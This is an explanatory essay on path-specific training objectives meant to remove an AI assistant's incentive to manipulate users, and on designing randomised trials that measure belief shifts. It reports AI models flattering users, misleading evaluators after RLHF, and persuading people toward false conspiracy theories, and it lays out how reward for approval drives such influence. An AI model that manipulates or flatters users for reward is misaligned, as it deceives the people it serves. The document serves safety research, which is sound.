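# Measuring whether conversations with an AI assistant change users' beliefs and preferences, as a test of anti-manipulation training

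## What a path-specific objective promises about users' beliefs

A path-specific objective is a rule for training an AI system that counts only some of the ways an action can bring in reward. The designers name a part of the world that they do not want the system to influence for reward, and the score leaves out any reward that an action earns through that part. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for cases where manipulation or deception would otherwise be rewarded. For an AI assistant, that part of the world is what its users believe and want. An assistant trained this way, or a path-specific assistant for short, should have nothing to gain from influencing its users' beliefs and preferences. It may still change them, and only measurement can show whether it does. Whoever runs or judges the measurement needs to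 know what the training promised.

### Two routes to a good rating

A man tells an assistant that his electricity bill is too high and asks for help cutting it. At the end he can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training makes the assistant more likely to give replies that earn a thumbs-up. The assistant can go through his tariff and find him a cheaper one. It can also convince him that the bill is normal for a house of that size, so that he no longer sees a problem and leaves content. Both replies can earn the same thumbs-up. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, two causal paths lead from the assistant's reply to the rating, one through the tariff and the other through the man's opinion of his bill.

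AI developers do use ratings of this kind in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company suspected that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

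Approval can also rise without the help improving. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model on a reward that imitated human judgements of its answers to questions about long texts. After the training, evaluators given three minutes per question approved of its answers more often, though the answers were barely more correct. They accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training.

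*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. After eight rounds, people who used the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and rated the assistant's responses about 9% higher. The incentive to change users' beliefs depends on the changed beliefs raising ratings, but the experiment cannot show that they did, since flattery may please people directly.

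Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate when it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A user's political views are a good example. There may be no defensible ranking of them, and even if there were, one might not trust a chatbot's designers to write it down. So the usual remedy of a better reward function is unavailable, or at least unattractive.

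The other term is control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a variable when changing that variable is a way for it to get more reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact test. It starts with an agent that already acts optimally, then recalculates the expected reward with the variable, and nothing else, responding as though the agent had taken a different action. The agent has a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some different action would change the expected reward in this way. The paper also proves that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram contains a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward, although a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

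### The objective, step by step

That result suggests cutting the chain, which Farquhar and colleagues do in the calculation of the score. The chain still exists in the world, because the man will inevitably read the reply and think something about it.

1. Split the state of the world into a robust part, *S*, and a delicate part, *Z*. Here *S* holds the tariff and the payments, and *Z* holds what the man thinks of his bill and what he wants done about it.
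2. Choose a default action, *ā*, such as a neutral reply that asks to see the last bill, and a policy for the turns that follow.
3. Work out the values that *Z* would have taken after the default action. Call them *Z*(*ā*).
4. Score each candidate action *a* by the return it would get if *S* responded to *a* in the normal way while *Z* took the values *Z*(*ā*).

Writing *U* for the total return, the two objectives differ in a single symbol:

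ordinary objective: E[ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) ]

path-specific objective: E[ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) ]

(The second line leaves out a constant that is the same for every action and so makes no difference to the choice.)

Suppose that a man who still thinks his bill is too high gives a thumbs-up to a reply offering a cheaper tariff 60% of the time, and to a soothing reply 10% of the time. Suppose also that the soothing reply usually persuades him, so it actually gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time. The ordinary objective then favors the soothing reply, 80% to 60%. The path-specific objective scores both replies as if his opinion had stayed where the neutral reply would have left it, so it favors the cheaper tariff, 60% to 10%.

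However, someone has to supply that 10, which is the rating the man would give if he had heard the soothing reply but his opinion had developed as if he had not. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no experiment can identify such a quantity for anything beyond the effects of a single time step, so estimating it requires a simulator or further assumptions.

They suggest three ways to estimate *Z*(*ā*). The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates how the user's beliefs would develop in conversation with a trusted policy, here a default assistant. If that simulation isn't feasible, a state baseline replaces it with a rule about how beliefs change on their own, for instance that worry about a bill fades a little each week. The crudest option is a fixed state, which keeps the beliefs at their recorded value and works if they would not have changed much anyway. All three remove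 the control incentive as long as the estimate does not depend, even indirectly, on the action it helps to score. If it did, there would again be a path from the action through the beliefs to the reward.

### A worked example with a river

Farquhar and colleagues show how a path-specific objective works in a very small world where an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person standing next to a river blocks the short route, and the person's position is the delicate state.

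| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
| Barge | person lands in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. A designer who anticipated this could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would lower the total to −1 and stop the agent from barging, but this remedy isn't available when the state is subtle. With a path-specific objective and a fixed state, the calculation assumes the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The short way is then worth nothing and barging gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1.

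In one variant, the agent acts at random one time in ten. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and then takes the short way because the person is already in the river. Its average return rises to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility would be desirable in many cases, but it may be a problem in a conversation. If each new reply starts from the user's current beliefs as its fixed state, then a belief that the assistant shifted by accident in its second reply will count as one of the user's own by the fifth, and replies that exploit it will score well.

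### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, which is closer to real users, reused a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system shows articles to a sample of users and earns a reward of 1 per click. Users who click become more loyal and turn up more often. By assumption, users also grow more interested in whatever topic they have just seen. A population of small neural networks learns to recommend articles, and every ten steps copies of the best performers replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and they used the path-specific score to decide which networks to copy.

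Over 100 runs, all three baselines kept preferences closer to their starting point than the ordinary score did, and the policy baseline kept them marginally closest. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. The method therefore succeeded, but preferences still drifted in every condition, including one in which the system picked articles at random and so had no incentives. The drift came from how the simulated users work. Seeing a topic increases their interest in it, so an accurate recommender changes their preferences by repeatedly showing them the same topics.

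In the same experiment, Krueger and his co-authors tried their own remedy of repeatedly moving the networks between different groups of users. This slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate and preferences ended up drifting more, so the remedy would have looked successful in a test that stopped early.

A path-specific objective removes the system's incentive to influence users' beliefs, but it doesn't prevent influence that occurs without that incentive. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare it with a penalty on any change in the user. They write that systems with such a penalty "try not to influence" the user, while path-specific ones "don't try to influence" the user. The penalty also gives a system a reason to stop users from developing new interests, which the path-specific objective does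 not.

Whether unmotivated influence matters depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate state is stable if influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but they describe stability as "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

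The limited evidence from people is mixed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, and another to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. With roughly fifty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result does not fit easily with the one-point shift that Cheng and colleagues found. Perhaps opinions about plastics are harder to change than a person's view of their own quarrel. However, people who had talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less sure of their opinion than people who had talked to the model without special instructions.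 Good information may rightly cause some of that doubt, so a shift alone does not amount to manipulation.

### Why a path-specific assistant might still shift its users

Users' beliefs will probably still shift somewhat even with an assistant trained this way, for four reasons: the shift can be a side effect, the choice of what counts as delicate can be wrong, the estimate of how a user's beliefs would naturally develop can be poor, and the training can be imperfect. A trial with the right comparison groups can partly separate these causes.

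The simulation demonstrates the problem of side effects. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition of a control incentive excludes these effects, so every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction without having a control incentive over it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content, given his current views, is also the content that would radicalise him. They credit Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* with the general problem, which is that when the delicate state and the reward are statistically related, a recommender can systematically influence the state without earning any reward through it.

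*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) places the path-specific objective among methods that judge actions by the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. In one of its examples, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would never get round to it on his own. An assistant that serves the ambition he would have had without it urges him on, and he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. His preferences have reversed, although the assistant gained nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence, because they use the term whenever every optimal policy changes preferences relative to inaction. By the definition of Everitt and colleagues, it is a side effect. The disagreement is partly about words, but a tester should know that before-and-after questions can detect the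 change without showing which of the two it is.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of *Z* as a complicated ethical decision. If the designers put the man's opinion of his bill into *Z* but forget his trust in the assistant, training still rewards replies that raise his trust, deserved or not. The simulation deliberately left loyalty out of *Z*, on the view that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Krueger and his co-authors give a less comfortable example, a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. The audience becomes more extreme even if no one's views change, in which case a study that follows individuals would find no change.

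If *Z* includes too much, the system may not learn. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which one player can earn reward only by influencing another player's bet. When trained with a path-specific objective, that player learned nothing, not even to report honestly. A chatbot helps people almost entirely by writing things they read and come to believe, so an assistant with every belief in *Z* would have little left to learn from. Designers will therefore have to leave some beliefs out of *Z*, and training can still reward the assistant for influencing those.

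The natural course is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this point about logged data. Records of a user under one policy do not readily show what the same user's preferences would have been had another policy been in place from the start, and the earlier policy may already have pushed those preferences to an extreme. A poor estimate does not restore the control incentive, but it does train the assistant to satisfy preferences the user would not naturally have had. If the default assistant flatters users, the score counts some opinions shaped by that flattery as natural. Using a fixed state has a different weakness. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot works from the preferences its user Charlie had at the outset. Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of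 thought, and the chatbot keeps encouraging them when he might otherwise have come to question them.

Imperfect training is the most ordinary of the four. The theorems describe agents that are optimal for the objective, which a real language model at best approximates. The model may also have habits from earlier training on approval that further training may not remove. Flawed training data can cause problems too. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks, where the prediction comes from a separate model of the user's original preferences. They warn that this works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. The equivalent for an assistant is a reward model trained on ratings from people whom an assistant had already persuaded. The reward would then reflect that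 persuasion, even though the objective's diagram shows no path through the user's beliefs.

No trial in which people converse with a path-specific assistant appears to have been published. The nearest test is a study by Sahbane and colleagues, which used two toy games and no human participants. In the other game, a weak player can put up a defence to look strong and avoid attack. Ordinary training produced this bluff, and path-specific training produced the honest policy. Both games last one step, and their optimal policies are easy to work out by hand. Ward and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent the method, leave its effect on manipulation in practice to further work. Evidence on how conversations affect beliefs therefore comes from trials of other assistants, such as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which measured how often a model strengthened or reversed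 people's beliefs, compared with static flip cards.

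## Choosing what to compare the assistant with

Suppose a tester asks users what they believe before and after they talk to a path-specific assistant, and a third of them change their minds. This result alone doesn't show whether the training worked. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports how 83 people's opinions changed after they discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed with them, or stayed balanced. A third of the people with the agreeing chatbot changed their opinion, but so did 31% of those with the balanced one. The disagreeing chatbot changed the minds of 59%, a figure that is meaningful only when compared with the balanced group's 31%.

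Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Someone who gives an extreme rating at first tends to give a milder one later, because the first was extreme partly by chance. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's immorality rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness when it was below. In both cases, it pushed the rating in the direction it would tend to drift anyway. The 53 participants also talked to a neutral chatbot about non-moral subjects, and the change in their ratings after those conversations shows how much drift to subtract from the change after the persuasive ones.

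Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines influence in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. By this definition, measuring influence on beliefs requires comparing what a user believes after a conversation with what the same user would believe if the conversation had gone differently. A rating taken before the conversation only records what the user believed then. No one can observe what a single user would have believed after a different conversation, but researchers can estimate the average from a second group that talks to a different assistant, provided they assign users to the assistants at random.

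### Three comparisons

A user's belief shift is their rating after the conversation minus their rating before it. Which groups' average shifts to compare depends on the research question.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Path-specific minus default assistant | The influence that remains after the training |
| Ordinary minus path-specific assistant | The influence that the training removed |
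| Any assistant minus active control | The total effect of the conversation |

The default assistant is the trusted one from the policy baseline. The ordinary assistant is the same model trained on the same data with the usual objective. People in the active control group have a conversation of similar length about an unrelated subject.

Comparing the path-specific assistant with the default one is the closest test of what the training was meant to achieve, but a difference between them may be a side effect and doesn't prove that the training failed. If there is no difference, the path-specific assistant may still change people, because the default can change them too. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, random recommendations served as the policy baseline and still changed the simulated users. If the designers used a fixed state as the baseline instead of a policy, there may be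 no default assistant to test, and the active control is the nearest substitute.

To find out what the training removed, the tester needs an ordinary assistant that differs only in its training objective. Last year's release or a rival's product would probably differ in other ways too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size that differed in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining on large amounts of text. When told to persuade people on political issues, the newer version moved opinions 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale. A difference of that size between two releases could easily hide the effect of a path-specific objective or be mistaken for it.

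The active control removes the effects of answering the questions twice and of spending ten minutes with a chatbot. It doesn't remove the effect of discussing the subject, so a trial also needs the default assistant. Some researchers skip the active control. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an assistant argue for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. They left out a control group because earlier trials with the same set-up had found essentially no change in people who talked to an AI about something else. That is reasonable where such trials exist, but a tester with a new set of questions has no earlier trials to rely on.

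Comparing the assistant with static text measures how much conversation adds to the effect of reading. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. An assistant could therefore look more manipulative than a leaflet simply because people talk to it.

### Why a trial cannot measure the path-specific effect itself

Beyond a single step, no experiment can by itself directly measure the quantity that the training maximises, although a direct measurement would be tidier. The example of the man with the electricity bill shows why.

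Suppose the assistant's first reply leads a user to switch tariff, and he gets a lower bill. The lower bill raises his rating because he has saved money, and the objective counts that effect. It also changes his opinion of his bill, which may raise his rating too, but the objective leaves that effect out. Scoring the reply therefore requires the rating he would give if he had received the lower bill but his opinion had developed as though he hadn't. A trial can't observe that rating, because it can give one person the lower bill and another the old bill, but it can't give anyone the lower bill together with the opinion they would have formed under the old one.

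*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows how to tell from a causal diagram whether experiments can recover an effect of this kind. The difficulty arises when the action changes a variable, here the bill, that affects the outcome both along a path that counts and along one that doesn't. More participants don't help, because experiments don't reveal how two responses would combine within one person. A simulator can run the same simulated man twice and splice the results. With real people, one has to assume something about how the responses are related, for instance that they are independent.

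A randomised trial therefore measures total effects, meaning how far people's beliefs end up from where another assistant would have left them, by whatever route. Arguably, this is what users should care about. A trial can test predictions that follow from a path-specific objective, but it can't confirm that a model is maximising that objective.

### A reversal test

One such prediction is that if an assistant influences a belief because doing so earns reward, rewarding the opposite belief should reverse the influence. Reversing the reward should change nothing if the assistant has no incentive to control the belief.

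Take the belief that a heat pump would cut one's heating bill, which is true for some houses and false for others. Let *b* be the user's rating of this belief after the conversation, from 0 to 100, and let *h* stand for everything else that earns reward, such as a correct answer about insulation. The tester trains one copy of the assistant with a bonus for a high *b* and another with a bonus for a low *b*. With *w* as the size of the bonus, the ordinary objectives for a reply *a* are:

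upward copy: E[ *h*(*a*) + *w* · *b*(*a*) ]

downward copy: E[ *h*(*a*) − *w* · *b*(*a*) ]

Path-specific training replaces *b*(*a*) with *b*(*ā*), the belief the user would have held after the default reply. This value is the same for every reply the assistant might choose, so the bonus becomes a constant and no longer affects which reply it chooses. Both copies then have the same objective, to maximise *h*, and should affect users in the same way, apart from chance differences in training.

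The test follows from the definitions, but nobody appears to have published a trial that uses path-specific copies to run it on people. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Average belief shift (invented) | Upward copy | Downward copy | Gap | Common drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +9 | −7 | 16 | +1 |
| Path-specific training | +2.5 | +2.1 | 0.4 | +2.3 |

The gap is the upward copy's shift minus the downward copy's, and the common drift is the average of the two. Path-specific training has cut the gap from 16 points to 0.4, so which belief earned the bonus now has little effect on how users' views shift. But people who use either copy still become about 2.3 points keener on heat pumps. A tester who had only the upward path-specific copy and a before-and-after question would have seen a shift of +2.5 and might have concluded that the training had failed.

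The other comparison groups can explain the common drift, which the reversal test can't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the default assistant shifts users by +2.0 and the active control by +0.2. Then 0.2 of the 2.3 points would come from talking to a chatbot about anything, 1.8 from discussing heat pumps with the trusted assistant, and 0.3 from whatever sets the path-specific copies apart. If the default assistant had not shifted users at all, nearly all of the drift would come from what sets those copies apart, as a side effect that the objective did not rule out.

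Two separately trained copies of the assistant will differ a little even when their rewards are identical. A careful tester would train several copies with each reward and treat the spread among copies with the same reward as noise. Any difference between copies trained with different rewards has to exceed that noise.

Legitimate content can also leave a gap between the two groups' beliefs. Suppose that instead of the artificial bonus, one copy earns commission on heat pumps and the other on gas boilers, and that the designers count a purchase as part of the robust state. The heat-pump copy gains nothing by praising heat pumps to change the customer's mind, but it does gain by explaining a government grant, because the grant makes a purchase affordable to someone who was already interested. A customer who hears about the grant will also think better of heat pumps. Customers of the boiler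 copy hear about service plans instead, so the two groups leave with different beliefs even though neither copy earned anything from the difference.

Farquhar and colleagues call such cases incentivised side effects and leave them to future work, suggesting path-specific agents as a tool. A tester could sensibly start with the bare bonus, where the definitions predict no gap, and then try commissions. If a gap appears only with commissions, giving both copies the same list of facts to cover would help show whether the content is responsible.

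### Reading the results

In the table below, "level" means that the results differ by less than a margin the tester fixed before the trial. The positive control is a group that talks to an assistant known to push the belief.

| What the trial finds | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Ordinary copies far apart; path-specific copies level with each other and with the default assistant | The training removed the influence that the reward had caused, and little else remains |
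| Ordinary copies far apart; path-specific copies level with each other but not with the default assistant | Both copies share a side effect, and the rewarded direction does not explain it |
| Ordinary copies far apart; path-specific copies closer together but not level | Imperfect training, a default estimate that depends on the reply, or a side effect of the content each reward favours |
| Ordinary copies level with each other | Ordinary training produced no influence that the trial could detect, so the path-specific objective gets no credit for removing any |
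| Path-specific copies level with the default assistant; all of them away from the active control | Discussing the subject changes minds, or the default assistant itself pushes people |
| Positive control level with the active control | The trial could not have detected a push, so none of the other readings holds |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. A developer who tests only the path-specific assistant and finds no influence cannot tell whether there was any influence to prevent.

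### The nearest published tests

Costello and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Because they changed the direction of influence by instruction, their trial cannot test the effect of a reward, but it illustrates the calculation with data from real people. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The gap between the two conditions is therefore 25.7 points, and the common drift, which is the average of the two changes, is about +0.8 points.

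The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The upward shift shrank to about 4.6 points while the downward shift stayed at 11.0, so the gap fell to 15.5 and the common drift became −3.2. About 91% of the participants' theories were false, so a rule against false arguments mostly hinders the side arguing for them. Common drift may therefore occur because the facts favor one side, and in the heat-pump example some of the 2.3 points could come from people learning something true.

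*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did use opposite rewards. The OpenAI researchers trained a model to solve school maths problems in two roles. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful role's work and worse at judging the sneaky role's. The effect therefore carried over to people who took no part in the training. However, the human results for the sneaky role come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The experiment also had no condition that removed the incentive, and judging whether a maths solution is correct is very different from forming an opinion about the world.

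Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, give a reason to keep the default assistant in a reversal test even when the gap matters most. They made a model warmer or colder towards its users by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity, and used the unaltered model as the midpoint. After a month of near-daily use, people who had talked to the warm versions gave AI ratings about 5 points higher for being actually conscious than people who had talked to the cold versions.

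The same trial let participants choose whether to say goodbye to their AI at the end. They said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but they said goodbye to the coldest version more often than its coldness would suggest, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. Someone who looked only at that average would have concluded that warmth had no effect on whether people said goodbye.

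### Trials that changed the training

Earlier research had already varied the reward used in training and measured the effect on people. The study by Wen and colleagues is old, but its design is still useful. Evaluators judged answers from a model before and after it was trained on approval, without knowing which version had written each answer, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. After the training, evaluators accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers, both in programming and on questions about long texts. In programming, they accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, up from 29.6%, even though they could run the code and had ten minutes for each.

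Wen and colleagues also trained copies on whether the answer was actually correct. These copies misled people far less, which suggests that the reward, rather than further training itself, caused the misleading behavior. On the text questions, however, training on correctness did not improve the model's explanations, which were so unconvincing that evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Some of the reduction in misleading people may therefore come from worse arguments, and a path-specific assistant could likewise pass a trial by giving unconvincing, unhelpful explanations.

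The closest human trial to a comparison of ordinary with path-specific training is by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. A shopper who rates an assistant straight after the conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can inflate that prediction. So they trained one copy of a small model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the rater during training. When ratings come after the outcome, the assistant no longer gains by making the shopper too optimistic about a product, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the shopper expected.

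Then 200 people shopped for items whose features only the assistant knew, such as a television that had to have 8K resolution. Each person was randomly assigned one of the copies, and the replies were written in advance.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
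| Usefulness of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The usefulness score was −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Immediate ratings were almost the same for both copies, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the effect.

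This is encouraging evidence that changing what the reward depends on changes how the assistant affects people. But under hindsight training, the assistant can still earn reward by changing what the shopper believes and therefore buys, as long as the purchase turns out well, so hindsight training is not a path-specific objective. Liang and colleagues inferred the effect on beliefs from choices and ratings. Their human trial also had no default assistant, so their figures measure how much influence the change in training removed but not how much remained.

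The best source for the size of effect to expect on opinions is Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed every assistant to persuade. They first trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. They then had other models draft at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the participant the one with the highest predicted change. This method rewards changing beliefs about as explicitly as possible, although it selected among replies and did not change the models' weights.

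Selecting replies in this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. For a small model with 8 billion parameters, the persuasive effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Selection added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily, perhaps because those models' draft replies were more alike.

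If rewarding one belief adds 2.3 points and rewarding its opposite subtracts 2.3, the gap in a reversal test would be between 4 and 5 points, compared with 16 in the invented example. This is a rough guess, because assistants without instructions to persuade may respond to a reward quite differently, but a tester should still plan for a small gap.

In the same experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than moral appeals or storytelling did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than a point. Reply selection added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. An assistant with an incentive to change beliefs may therefore do so mainly by supplying information, some of it wrong, and its conversations may not look manipulative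 to a reader.

### The positive control

A finding of no influence is informative only if the trial could have detected influence. The positive control tests this, and its effect should be close in size to the one the trial is meant to detect. Detecting a 13-point shift, like the one Costello and colleagues produced, would not show that the questions can detect a shift of 2 points. Their version limited to accurate arguments, which shifted beliefs by 4.6 points, is a better model. It also exposes people to far fewer falsehoods. Of its claims supporting the theories, 5.9% were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the accuracy rule.

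The tester also has to check that the assistant actually tried to persuade users. GPT-4o did so in at least 97% of conversations in the first two of these experiments, but the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. If the model used as a positive control refuses and the tester doesn't notice, the questionnaire would seem unable to detect persuasion even if it could.

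Researchers set out to change the beliefs of the positive control group, unlike the other groups, so they have duties to its members. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model, and they received a debrief at the end. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout the month. A consent form for a positive control should also warn that the assistant may argue for one side and may be wrong, even if the researchers don't reveal which belief they are trying to change until the end.

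A standard debrief may not undo the change. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained a month later, even though those participants had been through a debrief. In a more thorough debrief, Costello and colleagues told people that the assistant had misled them, then used a second AI conversation to rebut each false claim from the first. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

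That overshoot is welcome for a false conspiracy theory. On heat pumps or a tax policy, it would push people in the opposite direction, so the debrief on those topics should present the case on both sides. The tester should then ask the question a third time to check where people's views ended up.

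## Asking about beliefs and preferences before and after the conversation

In the heat-pump example, the belief was already chosen, and people could rate it from 0 to 100. In a real trial, researchers have to decide which beliefs to ask about, write the questions and choose when to ask them. Bad choices can hide the fact that the assistant pushed users toward a view, even when the comparison groups are right.

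### Which beliefs to ask about

The tester can start by listing, for each thing that earns the assistant reward, the changes in a user's mind that would increase that reward. The man with the electricity bill is more likely to press thumbs-up if he thinks his bill is normal, his problem is solved or the assistant knows a lot about energy. Each of these beliefs becomes a statement for him to rate. The list should include beliefs that the designers left out of the delicate state, such as trust in the assistant.

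The questionnaire also needs a few statements that the reward gives the assistant no reason to push. If ratings of those also move, the cause is probably something general, such as a better mood or a growing tendency to agree as the survey goes on. These statements have to be far from the subject of the conversation, because information about one thing can change beliefs about another. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) describes this as "cross-learning". For example, people who learn how immigrants affect the labour market may also revise their opinion of what immigrants cost the state. An opinion about gas boilers would therefore be a poor control for one about heat pumps.

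| Statement to rate | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| A heat pump would cut my heating bill | The reward favors a high rating |
| This assistant gives sound advice about energy | Trust may raise thumbs-up ratings, and the designers may have left it out of the delicate state |
| Gas boilers are a bad investment | Opinions on this will probably move together with opinions on heat pumps |
| The public library should open on Sundays | No plausible connection with the reward |

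Users' first ratings also need to leave room for change. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, asked Americans whether the government should negotiate drug prices, and about 95% were in favor before reading any argument. An argument that negotiation would save people money then had almost no effect, probably because hardly anyone was left to persuade. A reversal test needs room in both directions, so the tester should try the statements on a small group first and drop any that nearly everyone accepts or rejects. An open question in the same pilot ("What comes to mind when you think about heat pumps?") may bring up beliefs the tester hadn't thought of.

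It helps to have users rate several statements for each important belief. If the change in a single rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over four statements has an error of 5, as long as the errors are independent. Errors are usually somewhat correlated, so the real gain is smaller. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, suggest asking about the same belief in words, as a number and as a probability, though they warn that long and difficult questionnaires tire people or make them drop out.

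### Words, numbers and probabilities

A scale from "very low" to "very high" is easy to understand, but people disagree about what the words mean. Suppose the man rates his electricity bill "high" before the conversation and "normal" after it. He may have learned that similar households pay as much as he does, or the assistant may have persuaded him to call the same gap between his bill and theirs normal. Asking what a household like his typically pays each month would help separate the two, because a sum of money means the same to everybody. If people have little feel for the numbers, a reference figure next to the question reduces wild guesses, but it also gives them information, so every group should see the same one.

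For a statement that is either true or false, asking for a probability is better than asking "how much do you agree?", because a 70% chance means seven times in ten, while an agreement rating of 70 has no fixed meaning. However, many people find probabilities hard, and when a question splits a quantity into ranges (a saving of under £100, of £100 to £300, and so on), their answers depend partly on how the researcher chooses the ranges.

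A slider from 0 to 100 can record small changes in an individual, which a few categories mostly can't. For example, if beliefs are spread evenly along the scale and five categories stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, a push of 2 points moves only 8% of people into a new category. Each of those people appears to move by 25 points, so the group average still rises by 2, but the other 92% appear not to have changed. Coarse categories are therefore less of a problem for averages over large groups than one might expect, and they are adequate as a check on the slider.

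In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate statements on a slider before and after reading a short AI response to each. Participants rated how likely factual claims were to be true and how much they agreed with opinions. The slider could not rest on 50, because the researchers wanted everyone to take a side. That makes it easy to count how many people switched sides, but it forces people with no view to pick one, and a move from 49 to 51 counts as a switch. A tester who cares about small shifts should probably allow the midpoint and use the average change as the main result.

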